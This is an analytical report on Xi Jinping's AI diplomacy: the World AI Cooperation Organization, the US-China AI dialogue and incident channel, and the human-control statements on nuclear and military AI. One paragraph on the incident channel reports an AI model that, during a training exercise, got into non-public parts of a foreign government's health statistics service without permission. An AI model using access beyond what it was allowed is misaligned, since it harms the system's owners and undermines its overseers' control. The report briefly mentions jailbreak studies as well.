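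### Xi's keynote in Shanghai

The day after the signing, Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), begins with the American workshop at Dartmouth in 1956 where researchers first proposed the idea of artificial intelligence. Xi then compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and put four questions to the audience:

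- "How to get along with thinking machines?"
- How can people ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions?
- How can governance adapt to the ethical problems that technology creates?
- How can everyone benefit from AI when the divide between countries keeps widening?

He answered with four "observations", the first of which was about growth. He told the conference that AI is moving from the digital world into the physical one, and that countries should encourage open source and collaboration so that every industry can benefit. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China found the support for open source notable, because many people had begun to doubt that Chinese companies would keep giving away their best models. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Schaefer explained that they doubted it because training has become so expensive that companies need the revenue from closed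 models, and because more powerful open models are more dangerous to release.

In his second observation, Xi asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. He repeated his 2025 call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control", a phrase that also appeared in the 2023 Initiative. The Chinese text also mentions loss of control, but the official English translation of this passage mentions only "abuses and malicious use".

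In the next sentence, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. This is the standard Chinese complaint about American export controls. The 2023 Initiative contains a similar complaint, but in its paragraph on equality between states, and human control comes in the next paragraph. In Shanghai, Xi included both the complaint and human control in his observation on risk, and so made opposition to the controls part of his position on AI security. Chinese diplomats can now cite a single passage to ask for cooperation on safety and to reject restrictions that Washington justifies on security grounds.

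Xi's third observation was that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations, and that humanity's common values should shape it. His fourth was that countries should bring their strategies, rules and technical standards closer together and agree soon on a framework for global governance, with an important role for the UN. He also warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI". He called WAICO's founding a milestone in the history of AI and a response to the Global South.

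Xi then made three pledges for the next five years:

- 5,000 places for people from developing countries on AI training courses and seminars;
- centres for cooperation on AI applications with six regional groups: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS;
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

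Unusually for these texts, the promises are concrete enough for outsiders to check, but they are small. The training places come to about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, and Xi did not say how much money would go to any of the pledges. He did not offer chips or computing power, which many poorer countries lack, or promise joint testing of advanced models, though the courses could cover safety.

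### Influence, export controls and unequal access

Critics see the programme mainly as a bid for influence. Schaefer called WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way of getting developing countries to adopt Chinese AI. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 was more worried about norms. China promotes "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls its own part of the internet, which Caster argued means deferring in practice to state control of information. On this view, WAICO can have influence without replacing any existing forum. It can make Chinese practice seem normal by training officials and setting standards, and its members can then argue for that practice in more powerful bodies.

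Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, which published the collection, thought starting from norms might be a mistake. She saw WAICO mostly as a container for projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expected Chinese norms, if they spread, to spread through cheap models and infrastructure rather than documents. The record so far fits her account better, since Xi's pledges consist of training, applications and weather warnings, and WAICO has not yet issued any standards.

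That influence depends on a steady supply of cheap Chinese models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, pointed out in the same collection that companies which give their models away cannot charge much for them, so Chinese AI firms may run short of money. Government policy could also limit the supply. Arcesati mentioned media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models. Such restrictions would contradict the Initiative's own call for open-source sharing and make it harder to present American controls as the main obstacle to equal access.

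There is strong evidence that China uses the programme to oppose export controls. The 2023 text complains about them, state media put the complaint in the headline, and Xi repeated it in 2026. Before the autumn's US-China talks, the Chinese columnist Chen Xia listed access to technology and the easing of export controls among the issues "China truly cares about", according to Asia Times. But the problem may be real even if China has a selfish reason for raising it.

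The official reply is that access to AI and the power to make its rules are unequal. When China launched the Initiative, the Beijing analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times that countries which lag in AI should help set the rules rather than merely watch or obey. In November 2026 Economic Daily, a state newspaper, described AI governance as badly fragmented and developing countries as seriously under-represented in it. Guterres agreed with part of this view at the Shanghai conference. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's Initiative.

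His argument does not show that the world needed a new body in Shanghai. The UN had opened its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva eleven days earlier. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* treats the UN's forum and China's plans as separate developments, and describes China's plans as an ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure". WAICO's stated aim is to support the UN, which would reduce the overlap, but its members have not yet had time to show how they would do that.

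Many developing countries have responded warmly, but not all. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. Eight countries joined within two weeks, which suggests that the offer has some appeal. But according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives to the conference, and only 29 countries signed. Schaefer wanted to see a broader range of members before believing that the effort was gaining support, and most of the later signatories resembled the existing members.

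Signing also requires little of a government. Blablová attributed WAICO's appeal to the AI capabilities it might bring, and thought that erratic American policy on access to advanced models made China look like the steadier partner. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many governments want training and technology, but much weaker evidence that they share China's views on export controls or the internet.

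China has given no comparable answer to the criticism that the initiative's safety content is too general. Three years after the launch, it has still not proposed common risk levels or a way for one country to check another's tests. Blablová cited studies finding that some leading Chinese models are easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than their Western counterparts. She thought WAICO could do some good if it encouraged stricter testing. Its Council could set up a working group to do this, but when the foreign ministry described the organisation's focus in November 2026, it mentioned only practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

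## What has Xi said to foreign leaders about AI, and what was agreed?

The United States has stayed out of WAICO, so Xi has had to raise AI directly with American presidents. Their meetings have led to one round of talks under Joe Biden, a statement on nuclear weapons, and a dialogue and incident channel agreed with Donald Trump in 2026. None of these is a treaty, and the channel still has no published rules.

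### Woodside and Geneva

Xi met Biden at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, four weeks after announcing the Global AI Governance Initiative. According to China's readout, he named AI and climate change as newer areas of common interest and complained about American export controls and investment screening. Both governments said they had agreed to hold talks on AI. The White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced systems and improve safety, while the Chinese summary listed them among several areas for dialogue and cooperation.

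The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technology officials from the White House and the State Department. Yang Tao, the diplomat in charge of relations with North America, led China's delegation, which suggests that China saw the meeting more as part of the wider relationship than as a technical exchange. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and asked for the UN to be the main forum for AI governance. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

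### The nuclear statement at Lima

Xi and Biden met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's summary included the same point. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", wording very close to the Initiative's.

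The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment on nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. In Lima, Xi therefore agreed to a position that Western governments already held. He probably gave up little by doing so, since there is no sign that China planned to let a machine decide on a launch.

The statement is not a treaty. Nobody signed a common text, no legislature ratified one, and neither country can inspect the other's command systems. The leaders affirmed a need but did not promise to do anything, and they left "human control" undefined. The Lima wording does not rule out a case where an AI early-warning system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president orders retaliation a few minutes later. A human would have made that decision, but almost everything he knew would have come from the system.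 One advantage of the statement over most of what followed is that both governments published it.

### Trump, Beijing and the trade negotiators

When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, Xi listed AI among possible areas for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease, according to China's readout. In Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to start government talks on AI.

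The American side did not regard these as talks between equals. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He wanted to start from American "best practices" and "values" and then "roll those out to the world". Xi, by contrast, wants all countries to have an equal part in making the rules.

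By September Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). He met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, just before Xi's state visit. Their teams discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). The Americans proposed alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security.

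China's commerce ministry described this meeting as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round also dealt with tariff cuts and the extension of a trade truce. The dialogue was easy to arrange there because the negotiators already met regularly. But it also put AI safety on the same agenda as commercial disputes, so either side could offer concessions on one in return for concessions on the other.

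### What the two governments published in September

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and spent about 90 minutes with Trump in the Oval Office on the 24th. According to the Chinese readout, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that both countries had strong AI capabilities and might compete, but could cooperate even more. He said they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He proposed that they continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse and abuse. He added that AI "must be kept under human control".

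Xi's remark about not guarding against each other is probably a mild objection to chip controls. The risks he named were misuse and abuse, which are things people do with AI. Only the last sentence could also refer to a system that escapes its operators' control, but it is too short to show whether he meant that.

The same readout quotes Trump as telling Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Hours earlier, Trump had written on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. The White House had published no account of the meeting by the next morning. The post is better evidence of Trump's policy because it is in his own words and the readout is a Chinese paraphrase, though he may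 well have been more accommodating in private.

The results of the visit came out on 25 and 26 September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quoted the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the Chinese version.

| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
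| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The two texts match on nearly everything of substance, so both governments clearly accepted a dialogue and a channel. The names differ because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses it for the technology in general, so the American name does not limit the talks to future systems. The fact sheet presents the new term as one both leaders had agreed to use, but Chinese officials and media have kept writing "AI", and Xi's own readout in November also used "AI".

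China also announced that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, although a serious cyber incident might well involve both.

American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The dialogue can therefore help the two countries inform each other, but while Trump is president it is very unlikely to lead to the kind of institution the Initiative calls for.

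### What the incident channel would do

Bessent described the plan most fully in a New York speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". They would also have a direct line to alert each other to serious incidents. The aim was to guard against shared risks and avoid "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

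This agenda is so far only American. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), Xinhua's report on the same speech, mentions the shared risks and the misunderstandings but not model testing or the alert line. China had already agreed to the alert line in September, so its omission means little. The omission of testing matters more, because China's public summary of the September agreement also left it out. There is no good public evidence that Beijing has agreed to discuss how its companies test their models.

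EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was also unclear what a notification would contain.

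Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own country's models, but an official in Washington would have no agreed rule for deciding which incidents to report to Beijing. For example, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service without permission. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. It is unclear whether this incident would qualify, because the model entered a foreign government's system but did little apparent harm, and China was not the victim.

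Many of China's best models are open, so anyone can download and run them, and Beijing may not know about an attack that uses one. In that case, the first warning would have to come from the victim, which Bessent's description does not cover.

### Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for stronger communication and coordination "to guard against safety risks" of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is a little closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than his September emphasis on misuse. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) described the remark as being about "security risks". The Chinese word is presumably *anquan*,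 which can mean either "safety" or "security", so the English word "safety" is weak evidence of what Xi meant.

Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the leaders' meeting that day. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presented the two men's positions as contrasting approaches, which is fair, though Xi was asking for coordination between two governments and Trump was rejecting rules for everyone. Trump held the same view of global rules when he accepted the dialogue in September.

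The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. The Chinese readout does not mention this agreement. In the same interview, Bessent also described it as covering "major" military actions and operations. That commitment is narrower and might not cover a strike by a single drone, which the first version would.

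Either version covers far more weapons than the Lima statement but requires less human control. At Lima the leaders wanted people to control the decision, whereas a person who merely approves a machine's target list is "involved". Both governments also backed the Lima statement. Bessent's account is the only source for what was agreed at Shenzhen, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Xi may well have agreed to something like it, because it fits what he says about human control. But until China confirms the arrangement, it is weaker evidence of Chinese policy than the Lima statement.

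Neither government appears to have announced a separate session for the promised November round or published any results. Two days before the summit, they had still not announced a date. The Chinese readout mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel, and Bessent talked about military AI when he described the trip's achievements. He had said earlier that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may have treated talks there as the November round.

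### Other leaders

Xi has agreed to more detailed statements on AI with other presidents. In Paris on 6 May 2024, he and Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance. In it, both countries commit to safe and trustworthy AI and to the principle of "AI for good", and accept that they need to deal with the risks. The declaration also mentions personal data and the rights of people whose work AI systems use. China said it would take part in the AI summit that France was planning for 2025, and it did. It also signed the summit's final statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

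Ten days after the Paris declaration and two days after the Geneva talks, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement in Beijing. On AI, they agreed to consult regularly and opposed the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to hold back other countries. This repeats the Initiative's complaint about chip controls, which Russia had strong reason to share because it is under heavy Western sanctions.

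In the same month, Xi's government emphasised risks and rights with France and opposition to technological blockades with Russia. Both themes are in the Initiative, and China emphasises whichever one the partner will accept. The US-China texts contain far fewer principles than the French or Russian documents. But only the agreement with Washington provides a way to report an AI accident, which matters more than principles between the two countries with the most powerful models.

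### Are the talks worth having?

Sceptics can point out that the agreements have produced little. The Woodside agreement led to a single meeting. The Beijing agreement has led to a channel without rules and one acknowledged session, which was part of a trade negotiation. Neither agreement requires anyone to test a model, delay a release or disclose anything, so Xi can present himself as a responsible leader while giving up almost nothing.

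Sceptics also suspect that China wants the talks mainly to get chip controls relaxed. Chinese diplomats made clear in Geneva that Beijing does want this, but there is little sign that the talks have helped. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best that China could buy under licence. Michelle Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

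The United States shares the blame with Xi for the lack of obligations. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and a government that opposes binding rules in principle can hardly fault China for not offering them. If the United States did offer to limit its own laboratories, Xi would have to accept or refuse, which would be the first real test of his statements about human control.

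The better argument for the talks is that they could stop an accident from becoming a confrontation. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack, and he pointed to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network by mistake may look exactly like spying by a government. A quick message from the other government would help, even if the recipient only half believed it. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, though he warned that distrust could delay even that. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September agreements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" and less dependent on the two leaders personally.

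This case depends on China taking the call when an incident happens, and its record is poor. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has often withheld contact when it is angry, which is when an incident channel would be needed. Regular meetings between the people who would handle an alert might change that habit, and they would not require a treaty or a concession on chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could at least name those people and agree on what counts as an incident.
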